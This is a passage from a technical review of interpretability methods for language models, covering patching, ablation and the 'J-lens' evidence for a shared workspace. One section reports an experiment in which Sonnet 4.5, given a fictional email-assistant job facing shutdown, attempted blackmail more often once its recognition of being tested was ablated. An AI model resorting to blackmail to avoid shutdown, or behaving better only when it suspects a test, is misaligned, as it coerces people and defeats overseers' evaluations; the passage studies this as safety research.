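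Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, but earlier work found it contributes little to the task. The block computes 3,072 numbers and writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the block and another in the residual stream after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a negative value means it has grown.

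| What the patch replaces | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, the trained direction appears to carry the signal, but its effect mostly disappears without a part that nothing reads. Replacing the entire activation, which includes that direction, doesn't reduce the preference at all. The researchers even found an effective direction after giving the block random weights. In the residual stream, all three patches work. (No direction there is disconnected from every later head, so they counted a part as disconnected if the three main mover heads ignore it.)

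Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary activations usually extend partly along directions that later layers ignore, and that a patch involving such directions reveals a fact about the geometry of representations. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the original effect, so the correct direction counts as an illusion under the test.

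This example is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The remainder moves the output all the way to 5 when it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original test. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction take the role of the faithful one.

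The objection to the GPT-2 result is more serious, because patching the MLP direction changed which name the model predicted in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as failing to find any relevant structure, and compare it with about 85% in their own work on a different model. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component is important if patching it removes almost half of the preference, even if the answer rarely changes. The second experiment by Makelov and colleagues supports their argument. For facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, patches in the MLP blocks of a larger GPT-2 model did change the answer, and the effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part.

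The purest form of this problem cannot arise for the J-lens swap. If changes along a direction d never affect any later layer, the derivative of the output along d is zero on every prompt. The averaged Jacobian then maps d to zero, so every J-lens vector is perpendicular to d. The swap also acts on the residual stream, and nothing that earlier layers computed at a position can bypass an edit there. A weaker version of the problem is still possible, because a J-lens vector could combine a component that varies on the current prompt but has no effect there with one that is inactive there but matters in other contexts. But nobody trained the vectors to produce the answers in these tests, so there is no particular reason to expect such a combination to give the right ones.

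### Activations that the network never produces

Driving a dormant direction is one way an edit can create an activation unlike any that occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens with patching. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at about 1.41r from the centre. With enough patches, some patched activations will fall outside any natural shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

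Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on real models: patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. All three moved activations further from their natural distribution than natural activations differed from one another. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because a shift along directions that later layers ignore doesn't undermine a claim about behaviour. But an unusual activation could trigger mechanisms that are normally inactive. The output may then match the hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the edit may change behaviour in situations that the experiment doesn't cover.

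One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while learning the directions to patch. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this penalty reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate. The researchers present the method as a first step. It doesn't apply directly to the J-lens swap, which involves no such training.

The swap roughly preserves an activation's length if the two vectors are similar in length, but it can create unnatural combinations. For example, after "spider" becomes "ant", the rest of the activation still contains whatever else the model represents about spiders and webs. In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues double the strength of the swap. In the worked example, this would change the amounts from (2.4, 1) to (−0.4, 3.8), even though the definition of the J-space doesn't allow negative amounts.

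The best defence of the swaps is how specific their results are. An unnatural activation that happened to trigger unrelated machinery would be unlikely to produce six legs for an ant, or 133 when 63 replaces 21. In the arithmetic case, patching with averaged activations also identified the same layers as the lens. This check is useful but not decisive, because Grant and colleagues found that differences of means also produce unnatural activations. Such activations seem more likely to distort the measured size of an effect than to mislead us about whether it exists, since a swap might fail only because later layers process a new combination poorly.

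### When the model writes at length

Most results so far concern one-token answers, which researchers can read directly from the model's scores. Longer outputs are harder to interpret because each token the model writes becomes part of its input.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an assistant with access to a company's email. In the emails, an executive plans to shut the assistant down that day and is having an affair. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. The researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for a list of such words throughout the workspace layers and collected 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario. With the ablation, the model said it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from 0.

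The model may have behaved worse because it stopped recognising the test internally. Nanda's more mundane explanation is that ablating the vector for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write that word. If the model hasn't written in its reasoning that the situation is a test, it is more likely to continue as if the situation were real. The ablation could then have changed the behaviour by changing the written reasoning, without removing any internal judgement that the model would otherwise have acted on.

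Nanda still expects some of the effect to be real, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. There were about 50 such responses, and at the rate seen after the ablation, they should have included three or four attempts. This evidence is weak, especially because those responses may have come mostly from particular versions of the scenario. Blocking the same words in the output while leaving the activations alone would show how much of the effect comes from the text alone.

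The objection does not apply to the spider test, because the model writes nothing between the edit and the answer. It applies only partly to the rhyme. The model could have written the final "light" because it had already written "morning", but no earlier change in the text can explain "morning", since that is the first word that changed.

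## Which tasks depend on the space

A successful swap shows that a representation influences the answer, but not that the network needs it. For example, editing the "spider" representation may change the network's answer about the number of legs, even if the network could find that number another way. To test whether a task depends on a representation, researchers remove the representation and check whether performance gets worse.

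### What an ablation removes

An activation always has a value at each coordinate, so removing a piece of content means replacing it with something else. Suppose one coordinate averages 10 across ordinary texts and rises to 12 when the text is about France.

- *Zero ablation* sets it to 0. This removes the signal about France, but also the constant 10, which later layers may rely on. The output can get worse for that reason alone.
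- *Mean ablation* sets it to 10, which removes only what differs between texts. When researchers do this to many coordinates at once, the averages may form a combination that no real text produces.
- *Resampling ablation* copies the value from a randomly chosen text, perhaps 7. The value is a natural one, but it carries information about the wrong text, so it can mislead later layers as well as deprive them.
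- *Projection ablation*, the kind described earlier, removes only the component along a direction v. If v has length 1, the result is h′ = h − (v · h) v.

Projection is the most targeted of these, but it sets the component along v to zero, which may be an unusual value. It also disturbs overlapping concepts and does not remove anything the network encodes about the same concept in other directions.

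Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, used projection to test whether a model uses the properties that a probe can decode. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the probe's direction from the activations. They repeated this on the remaining activations until no linear probe could beat guessing, then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. The procedure can remove hundreds of directions, which would do some damage whatever they encoded, so the researchers compared it with removing the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

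### Removing the strongest J-lens vectors

*Amnesic Probing* removes one property everywhere, whereas *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removes whatever is most active in the J-space at the time. At each token position, across a band of layers, the ablation projects out the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors. It leaves in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because removing them could simply stop the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions cover different ranges of layers.

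Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step factual questions from almost perfect to near zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. The contrast is limited as evidence, though, because many words in ordinary text are easy to predict from the few words before them, and a badly damaged model could still get those right.

The predictions that changed included ones that depended on the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech and the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated vectors often corresponded to words for these things. Without them, the model still wrote fluently, but its predictions were more generic.

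Gurnee and colleagues then ran the ablation on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score stays at or near that of the intact model, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Score falls well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Two-step questions, analogies, translation, writing sonnets, summarising, trivia questions, decoding a Caesar cipher (in which every letter is shifted by a fixed amount) |
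| Score depends on whether the model writes out its working | School maths problems, answered directly or step by step (two tasks) |

The ablation does much less damage on maths problems when the model writes out its working than when it answers the same problems directly. According to Gurnee and colleagues, this is because a model that answers directly has to represent every intermediate result internally until it finishes. A model that writes out its working can read an intermediate result such as "21" back from the text, so each new step requires only a short internal calculation.

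The ablation skips likely output tokens, which probably contributes to this difference. When the model is about to write "21" as part of its working, that token is among its most likely next tokens, so the ablation does not remove its vector. When the model answers directly, 21 is only an intermediate result, so this exemption does not apply. The comparison therefore changes both whether the result is available in the text and whether the ablation removes it when the model computes it.

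The study also includes a control that removes random directions over the medium range of layers for the two-step questions and ordinary text, but the fourteen-task comparison has no such control. Removing random directions usually changes an activation only slightly. In a stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 0.2% of an activation's squared length, while the ten most active J-lens vectors contain much more. A fair control has to change the activation by as much as removing the J-lens vectors does. The team matched the sizes in a separate set of experiments on how Claude models describe experiences, but not here.

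### One fact, several uses

Tasks differ in many ways besides their use of the J-space, so a cleaner test holds the relevant information fixed and varies only how the model must use it.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a question and a short passage in a language the passage didn't name, such as Spanish. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

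| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

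Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all six tasks, so something can be present in the J-space during a task without affecting how the model does it.

However, the swap covered the question but not the passage. The model could have continued the passage using its unedited activations at the Spanish words, and detected the French sentence by comparing unedited activations from different parts of the passage. The experiment shows that the two groups of tasks respond differently to the same edit, but a swap over the whole text would be a stronger test of whether the model can continue the passage without the J-space.

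*JLence*, a reproduction on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, did not find this selectivity. A patch from Spanish to French changed the model's answer about the language, but it also turned the continuation into fluent French. The difference could come from model size or from details of the edit, such as its strength and the layers and positions it covers.

The second experiment used line length. When a text has line breaks at a regular width, a language model can continue it with breaks in about the right places, so it must track the number of characters in each line. The researchers gave the model short passages of this kind and one of three tasks: continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number written as a word.

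In one example, the model continued the text with a suitable line break, and no numbers appeared among the top J-lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. When asked for the line length, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of the length written as a word, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number. The team then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, at every position. The stated length changed to 65 (an exact replacement would have given 66) and the first letter changed to "S", but the line break did not move. The results were similar across eleven passages.

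This swap avoids the main problem with the language experiment because it covered the whole prompt. But when the model continued the text, the swap had no numbers to exchange, so the unchanged line break adds little to the finding that the numbers were missing. More importantly, the model can use the length of a line without representing it in the J-space, and does represent it there when a question calls for it. However, the lens would not detect a length encoded as something other than a number word or digits, even if many parts of the network could use it.

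### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Another experiment adapts a test from psychology. When something primes people to say a word, they can say it without being aware of what prompted it, but deliberately avoiding the word seems to require awareness. Psychologists therefore compare people's performance when they are free to give the primed word with their performance when they must give a different one.

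Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a country *not* described. They kept 63 items on which the intact model did both reliably, for example giving "France" a probability of at least 85% when it was correct and at most 15% when it was wrong. Then they ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept in either the early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the way through the network) or the late ones (75% to 92%).

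Late ablation made the model less likely to output "France" under both instructions. This fits the idea that the late layers represent the word the model is about to output. Early ablation had almost no effect on naming, but it made the model about five times as likely to output "France" when instructed to avoid it. The model seems to use the early representation to rule the word out.

This is hard to explain as general damage. The team had selected items on which the model almost always avoided the word, so any random disturbance would tend to make failures more common. To check for this, they suppressed another concept from the same category with an equally large edit, and it had only a slight effect. Removing "France" from the activations made the model more likely to say it, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

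Naming may normally use the early vector even though it survived early ablation, since later layers could work out the country again from the sentence's mention of the Louvre. In the avoidance task, the same recomputation might happen too late to block the answer. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of when the model needs the concept than of whether it needs it.

### Self-repair and incomplete removal

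Recomputation of this kind is an example of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network make up for an ablation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a clear case in GPT-2 small. On the sentences about John and Mary, they disabled the mover heads that copy the correct name to the output. Other heads, which normally contribute little, then took over part of the copying. Someone who looked only at the output would have underestimated how much the original heads contribute in the intact network.

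*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports self-repair for J-lens vectors. The researchers studied Ouro, a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. They removed the direction for the concept a question was about, such as a country whose capital the model had to name. When they removed it throughout the computation, the model kept its original answer in 71% of cases. When they removed it only during the second loop, the model always kept its answer, because later loops computed the concept again. Removing an unrelated word's direction also never changed an answer, so the second-loop result alone would have suggested that the concept didn't matter. When the researchers removed ten directions at once, later loops restored the single concept but not the rest of what had been removed.

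The ablation of Sonnet 4.5 is fairly well protected against self-repair because it removes ten vectors at a time and acts on a range of layers. If one layer restores a concept, the ablation can remove it again at the next. Self-repair is a bigger concern for the light version and for ablations of a single concept.

Incomplete removal is a more serious problem for the claim that some tasks don't need the J-space. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and the ablation removes only ten, so the model may still do a task using the others. Nanda adds in a commentary that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions a model uses, so ablating one removes only part of the concept. Nanda and two colleagues encountered this problem in an open Qwen model while studying Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", which appear in the J-lens when a sentence is ambiguous. Ablating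 the vectors for these tokens had little effect on whether the model recognised a pun or a poem. Steering against them, which pushes the activation past zero in the opposite direction, made the model miss the pun or poem more often.

The tasks that survive ablation may therefore need the J-space less than the others do, or tolerate a weaker version of its contents. The results do not show that these tasks bypass it entirely. Ablating more vectors step by step, while checking that ablating random directions of matched size does less harm, would help distinguish these possibilities.

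### Harder tasks and automatic ones

A difficult task may fail under any kind of damage, so its failure alone doesn't show that it depends on the space. If a disturbance makes each step go wrong 20% of the time, a one-step task still succeeds 80% of the time, but a five-step task succeeds only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Errors accumulating across steps cannot explain the whole pattern. If classification stays almost perfect under heavy ablation, each step must be nearly unaffected, so a task with two such steps should also stay almost perfect. But heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, even though the intact model answered them easily.

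The tasks also differ in format, which could matter. Nearly all the tasks that survive the ablation give the model a few options to choose from or a passage that contains the answer, while nearly all those that fail require it to produce its own words. Choosing among four options tolerates a lot of noise because the right one only has to score higher than three others, whereas an open answer has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary. The ablation may also damage open answers more, because it spares the likely *next* tokens but not words that the model is preparing to say later, such as a planned rhyme in a sonnet.

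Maths problems with written working count against this explanation, since they require a long open answer and the model still does fairly well on them after the ablation. A lighter ablation, limited to the first third of the workspace layers, also counts against it, since it only slightly reduced the quality of short stories. The best test would be to change the format and keep the content. If the model could still answer two-step or trivia questions after the ablation when they were multiple-choice, the format would explain much of the difference.

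Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as requiring flexible reasoning. They acknowledge that this grouping is not always intuitive, and suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model. That is a legitimate choice, but it makes "automatic tasks do not need the J-space" true by definition. The claim can be a discovery only if researchers have another way to decide which tasks are automatic.

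How much deliberate thought a task seems to need doesn't reliably predict whether it depends on the J-space. Most people would have to think through exam questions in law or medicine, yet the model can still answer them without the J-space. It fails at trivia questions, which seem to need only simple recall, even though the study lists one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing. Some trivia questions combine several clues, which might explain this. Gurnee and colleagues also give a more precise criterion, which is that the J-space matters when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever later process the context calls for. This fits the language and line-length experiments well, but the researchers don't know how general it is and say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

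Predictions from outside the data avoid the circularity, and neuroscience provides some. In one form of conditioning, an animal or person learns that a first stimulus, such as a tone, predicts a second. This learning can happen without awareness if the two overlap in time, but it seems to require awareness if they are separated by a second or two, presumably because something has to keep the first stimulus available. Dehaene and colleagues suggested looking for an equivalent in Claude. In the resulting test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, J-space ablation impairs the model's prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

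This is better evidence than a comparison between sonnets and exam questions, because only the gap changes and the prediction came before the result. But longer gaps also make the task harder, so the test still needs a control that does equal damage outside the J-space.

### What a double dissociation would require

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study brain injuries. If a patient can recognise faces but cannot read, reading may depend on the damaged area, or it may be harder and so more easily disrupted. The second explanation becomes much less plausible if another patient, with damage elsewhere, can read but cannot recognise faces, because reading would have to be the harder task for the first patient and the easier one for the second. This pattern is called a *double dissociation*.

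A double dissociation for the J-space would require two ablations of equal size in the same model, tested on tasks that the researchers had classified beforehand. Ablating the J-space would impair flexible tasks and spare automatic ones, and an ablation outside it would impair automatic tasks and spare flexible ones. The fourteen-task experiment supplies only a version of the first result. The language experiment also lacks its counterpart, an edit outside the J-space that makes the model continue a Spanish passage in French while still reporting that the passage is in Spanish. For line length, the counterpart would be an edit that moves the line break without changing the length the model reports.

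The naming experiment does have the crossed pattern. Early ablation impairs avoiding a concept but not naming it, while late ablation impairs naming and, if anything, helps with avoiding. This is good evidence that J-lens vectors have different functions at different depths. But both ablations act on the J-space, so they don't test for a division between the J-space and the rest of the network. The effects of late ablation are also unsurprising, because the J-lens selects directions that make the model say a given word.

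*JLence* comes closest to comparing damage inside and outside the J-space. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the author removed either 40 fixed directions that summarise the J-lens vectors or 40 random directions.

| Directions removed | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of J-lens vectors | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

*JLence* treats this as a failure to reproduce the selectivity, because removing random directions damaged reasoning almost as much as removing the J-lens directions. That is a fair objection to the claim that reasoning depends especially on the J-space. However, removing the J-lens directions hurt reasoning more than automatic abilities, and removing random directions did the reverse. Differences in task difficulty alone would not predict this reversal, but it is not a double dissociation, since both ablations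 damaged both kinds of task. A fixed set of 40 directions also only roughly approximates contents that change from one token to the next. When *JLence* instead removed the most active J-lens vectors at each position, in two smaller Qwen models, reasoning did not collapse, and removing random directions did at least as much damage.

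## Whether many parts of the network can use the same representation

A task can depend on a representation that only one part of the network uses. If removing the representation of "France" stops a network from naming the country's capital, the representation may have been available only to the circuit that looks up capitals. A representation is accessible only if several parts of the network can use it, so researchers have to keep the representation fixed and vary which part uses it.

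Researchers can test whether many parts of the network can use the same representation by making a single edit to it and asking the model many different questions. They can also examine the weights, which show which components could respond to a direction, but not whether they do so on real text. A third method is to disable the components that seem to pass the represented information to other parts of the network and check what stops working.

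A shared representation is useful only for concepts that many circuits use. In a commentary published alongside one by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda notes that if a circuit reads a concept from only one other circuit, the two may use a private direction. Sharing also requires all the circuits to settle on the same direction. Nanda hypothesizes that each training example pushes a few circuits towards a somewhat arbitrary direction, but that these pushes tend to be slightly biased towards the direction that makes the model say the word for the concept. Over many examples, the bias would add up while the arbitrary parts cancelled out. This would also explain why a lens built from output tokens finds shared representations.

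### One swap, many questions

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues wrote unfinished sentences about France, each needing a different fact to complete it, such as the country's capital, main language or continent. They made the same edit for every sentence, swapping the J-lens vector for France with the one for China at every token position across a band of middle layers. The model completed the sentences with China's capital, language and continent.

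The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Each category had four members, giving 12 ordered pairs to swap, so there were 48 trials per category and 192 in all. A trial succeeded if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's first choice. This happened in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101, or 53%.

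The average combines categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps with months and animals succeeded in 34 of 96 trials, more often with months than with animals. The six failures with countries involved at most six of the 12 pairs, so the swap worked on all four questions for at least half the pairs. This is good evidence that the network uses one representation of a country for several purposes, but the evidence for the other categories is much weaker.

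In most of the failed trials, the model still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the answer for the new concept was often further down its list. Together with the gains from doubling the strength, this suggests that many swaps moved the model toward the new answer, but not far enough for the model to give it.

Gurnee and colleagues could predict which swaps would work from how strongly the original concept was present beforehand. They measured this strength as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the positions of the concept and the answer. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. Part of this relationship follows from the swap itself, which does almost nothing when an activation contains little of either concept. The correlation therefore explains why some swaps failed, but it doesn't show whether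 the model uses the J-space for those concepts.

### How many readers a successful swap implies

The network could answer several questions correctly even if only one part of it reads the edited vector. In Nanda's account of how models recall facts, MLP blocks processing "Michael Jordan" look up many facts at once, such as basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which one is needed. Attention heads later retrieve the relevant one. If models recall facts about countries the same way, the lookup might be the only process that reads "China". It would write "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" into the stream together, and attention heads would then retrieve the one relevant to each question.

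If the same neurons retrieve all the facts, such a lookup counts as only one part of the network using the representation. If different neurons retrieve different facts, it counts as many. To test this, researchers could identify the components that respond to the swap under each question and disable them one group at a time. If the model could no longer name capitals but could still name languages, then separate components would be using the representation to answer the two questions.

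Alternatively, the network may not do a lookup at all, as in Nanda's "Frenchness" account. The France direction would then be useful for several questions, but only the final matrix that scores the tokens would need to use it. The layer-by-layer swaps described earlier are evidence against this, at least for two-step questions.

Some failures could also occur because the model retrieves facts about a month or an animal before the edited layers begin. Editing the concept in those layers would then be too late to affect which facts it retrieved.

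### Why number words fail

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small whole numbers outside the J-space, in which case these numbers are not part of the shared format. Or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens, in which case they could be fully accessible even though the lens missed them.

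Other results from the same study support parts of both. In the arithmetic example, swapping the computed values redirected the answer, but swapping the first two numbers in the prompt did not. Numbers the model has worked out may therefore enter the J-space when numbers it has just read do not. The number words in the failed trials were ones the model had just read, since they appeared in the prompts.

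The researchers also applied the J-lens to the weights of units involved in two-digit addition. One unit reads two sets of numbers, those ending in 5 and those whose last two digits are near 95, and its output promotes sums ending in 95. At least part of the addition computation therefore reads directions that resemble the J-lens vectors for numerals. This makes it less likely that all arithmetic happens in an unrelated format, but it provides little evidence about number words.

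A direct test would be to derive directions for the number words by averaging activations over many prompts, instead of using the lens, and then repeat the swap. If all four answers changed, the model would have a shared representation that the J-lens failed to match.

### How strongly the MLP blocks respond

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights to see whether the network favours J-space content when passing information to later layers at the same position and, through attention heads, to later positions.

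For the first route they defined the *MLP gain* of a direction v. They feed v, scaled to length 1, into the next layer's MLP block and compare the length of the output with the typical result for random directions r:

gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median of |MLP(r)|

A random direction has a gain of about 1. J-lens vectors also have a gain near 1 in the early layers, but their gain rises to about 10 in the workspace layers and falls again near the end. The gain stays near 1 in all layers for directions along which individual neurons in the previous layer write. These directions are a useful comparison because the network does write along them, whereas it may never use a random direction.

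Gurnee and colleagues call the gain a first approximation, because an MLP block's response to a direction depends on what else the activation contains. A more basic problem with using the gain as evidence of accessibility is that it measures only the size of the response, and a large response could come from a few very sensitive neurons or from thousands of slightly sensitive ones.

A second measurement comes closer to counting how many neurons use the J-space. The researchers divided 12,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder into six equal groups, according to how sharply each direction's J-lens scores single out a few tokens. For every neuron, they found the direction that best matched its input weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the group most closely tied to the J-space contained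 the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the group least tied to it contained the best match for 6%. Output weights showed the same pattern, but it was strongest in the late workspace layers. Many neurons therefore seem to read from the J-space soon after it forms, while writing to it is more common closer to the output.

In a version without the autoencoder, each neuron could match either a J-lens vector or a direction from a neighbouring layer's neurons, with equal numbers of each available. The share matching a J-lens vector rose from about 15% before the workspace layers to between 60% and 65% within them, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

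These figures show that many neurons read from the J-space, but accessibility requires many neurons to read the same representation. The figures would look the same if each concept had its own small set of readers. For each direction, the study also sums the squares of its unusually strong matches with neurons. This measure is more relevant, and J-lens vectors score well above random directions on it, but one very strong match can contribute as much as several moderate ones. Counting the strong matches for each concept would be a simple improvement.

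In a few cases the researchers could identify what a reader does by using a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate an MLP block with units that are easier to interpret. One unit reads the concept of water in several languages, along with signs of French text, and writes the beginning of "eau". Similar units do the same for the French words for love and game. These are convincing examples of a component using a general concept for a specific job, but the researchers hand-picked them and show only one reader for each concept.

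### Heads that relay content between positions

In each attention head, two matrices control what the head copies. Their product, W_OV, maps a vector v at an earlier position to the vector W_OV v that the head adds at the current position.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for what they call broadcast heads, which specialise in relaying J-space content. They scored every head in the workspace layers in two ways.

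*Strength* is the average length of W_OV v over all J-lens vectors v, divided by the same average for random directions. A head with high strength writes more when it receives J-space content than when it receives a random direction.

*Faithful copying* measures whether the output still identifies the concept that went in. For each concept, the researchers rank the J-lens vectors of all the concepts by their cosine similarity to the output. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct concept. Suppose a head receives France, Spain and banana, and its outputs have the following cosine similarities.

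| Input | With France | With Spain | With banana | Rank of the correct concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Spain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Banana | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 |

The score is (1 + ½ + 1)/3, or about 0.83. The researchers then subtract the head's score on random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets zero.

They ranked the heads on each score and selected the top 1% by each head's worse rank, so a selected head had to do well on both. To check whether any set of directions would yield high-scoring heads, they repeated the search with other sets, including the output directions of MLP neurons and autoencoder directions with strong, weaker or little connection to the J-space. The most careful control was a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. Rotation preserves the lengths and angles within the set, so if the heads'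 high scores came only from how the vectors cluster, the rotated copy should yield equally high scores.

The heads selected for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any comparison set. Among the autoencoder directions, those most closely tied to the J-space had the best relay heads. Most of the heads selected for J-lens vectors are in the first half of the workspace layers.

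Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive as evidence of a single shared mechanism. The scores are averages, so a head might copy one part of the J-space very well and ignore the rest, or copy all of it imprecisely. The example above illustrates the second possibility, since the head gets the maximum score for France although the similarity between its output and the original is only 0.30. Some loss is unavoidable, because J-lens vectors in the workspace layers spread over most of the stream's dimensions and a single head can carry only a few of those dimensions. Superposition might still let a head carry many concepts in so few dimensions, as long as few concepts are present at once, which is another reason to expect imperfect copies.

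The study also measured how closely J-lens vectors match the attention weights as a whole. The match is much stronger for the weights that determine what heads copy than for those that determine where heads look, though both are better than chance. So attention seems mainly to move this content around, and is less often directed by it. The match score reflects variation between heads, so a high value indicates that some heads specialise in the content, but it isn't evidence that most heads can read it.

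### Disabling the relay heads

The weights show only what the heads could do. To see what they contribute on actual text, Gurnee and colleagues set the relay heads' output to zero at every position. For comparison, they did the same to five random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

| Measurement | Relay heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
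| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports an injected concept (54% when intact) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the relay heads mainly affect what the J-space contains and have little direct influence on the model's predictions. The comparison with random heads makes this less clear. Disabling the relay heads removes 33% of the top J-lens tokens, about 2.4 times the 14% that disabling random heads removes, and changes 2.5 times as many next-token predictions, so the relative effect is about the same on both measures. The two measures are also hard to compare, since a list of 25 tokens is easier to disturb than a single top choice, especially in ordinary text, where the next word is often obvious.

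The random heads are also an imperfect control. The researchers chose the relay heads because these heads write strongly along J-lens vectors, so removing them was bound to change J-lens readings more than removing average heads would. Heads that write equally strongly along other directions would be a better comparison.

The result for injected concepts is much more informative. The researchers add a concept's J-lens vector to the activations on the user's message, and the model later has to say what it detects. Some attention heads must carry that information from the message to the answer. The drop from 54% to 9% means that a small set of heads carries most of what the model needs for its reports, across many different concepts, and that other heads mostly fail to take over. General damage is an unlikely explanation because disabling random heads had no such effect. Ablating the J-space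 also reduces the experiential language the model uses when it describes its own experience. Disabling the relay heads produced about a third of that reduction, while disabling random heads produced almost none.

This is stronger evidence that the concepts share a route than that many parts of the network use them. All the concepts pass through the same heads, but the injection test only examines their use in a verbal report. Repeating the France-to-China swap with the relay heads disabled would show whether answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents also depend on those heads.

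Most of the J-space's contents also remain when the relay heads are removed. Some of these contents may be computed at the position where they appear, so they need no relay. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones, as they do in GPT-2 small.

### Directions chosen for their influence

Butlin and colleagues raise a more general objection. The J-lens finds directions by their effect on the model's outputs, so we should expect it to find directions with large effects inside the network. Even if each direction had its effects through its own circuits, the set would still look unusually influential.

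The lens is defined so that, ignoring the final normalisation, adding a small vector δ to an activation changes a token's score by v · δ on average, where v is the token's J-lens vector. For a δ of fixed length, this average change is largest when δ points along v. The average includes effects on later positions, which can arise only if attention heads carry information there, so directions that heads relay well are more likely to become J-lens vectors.

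The controls only partly address this objection. The rotated vectors show that the shape of the set doesn't explain the results, and the neuron directions show that the network doesn't amplify everything it writes. But neither the rotated vectors nor the neuron directions were chosen for their effect on the output, so we would expect both to do worse even if the objection were correct.

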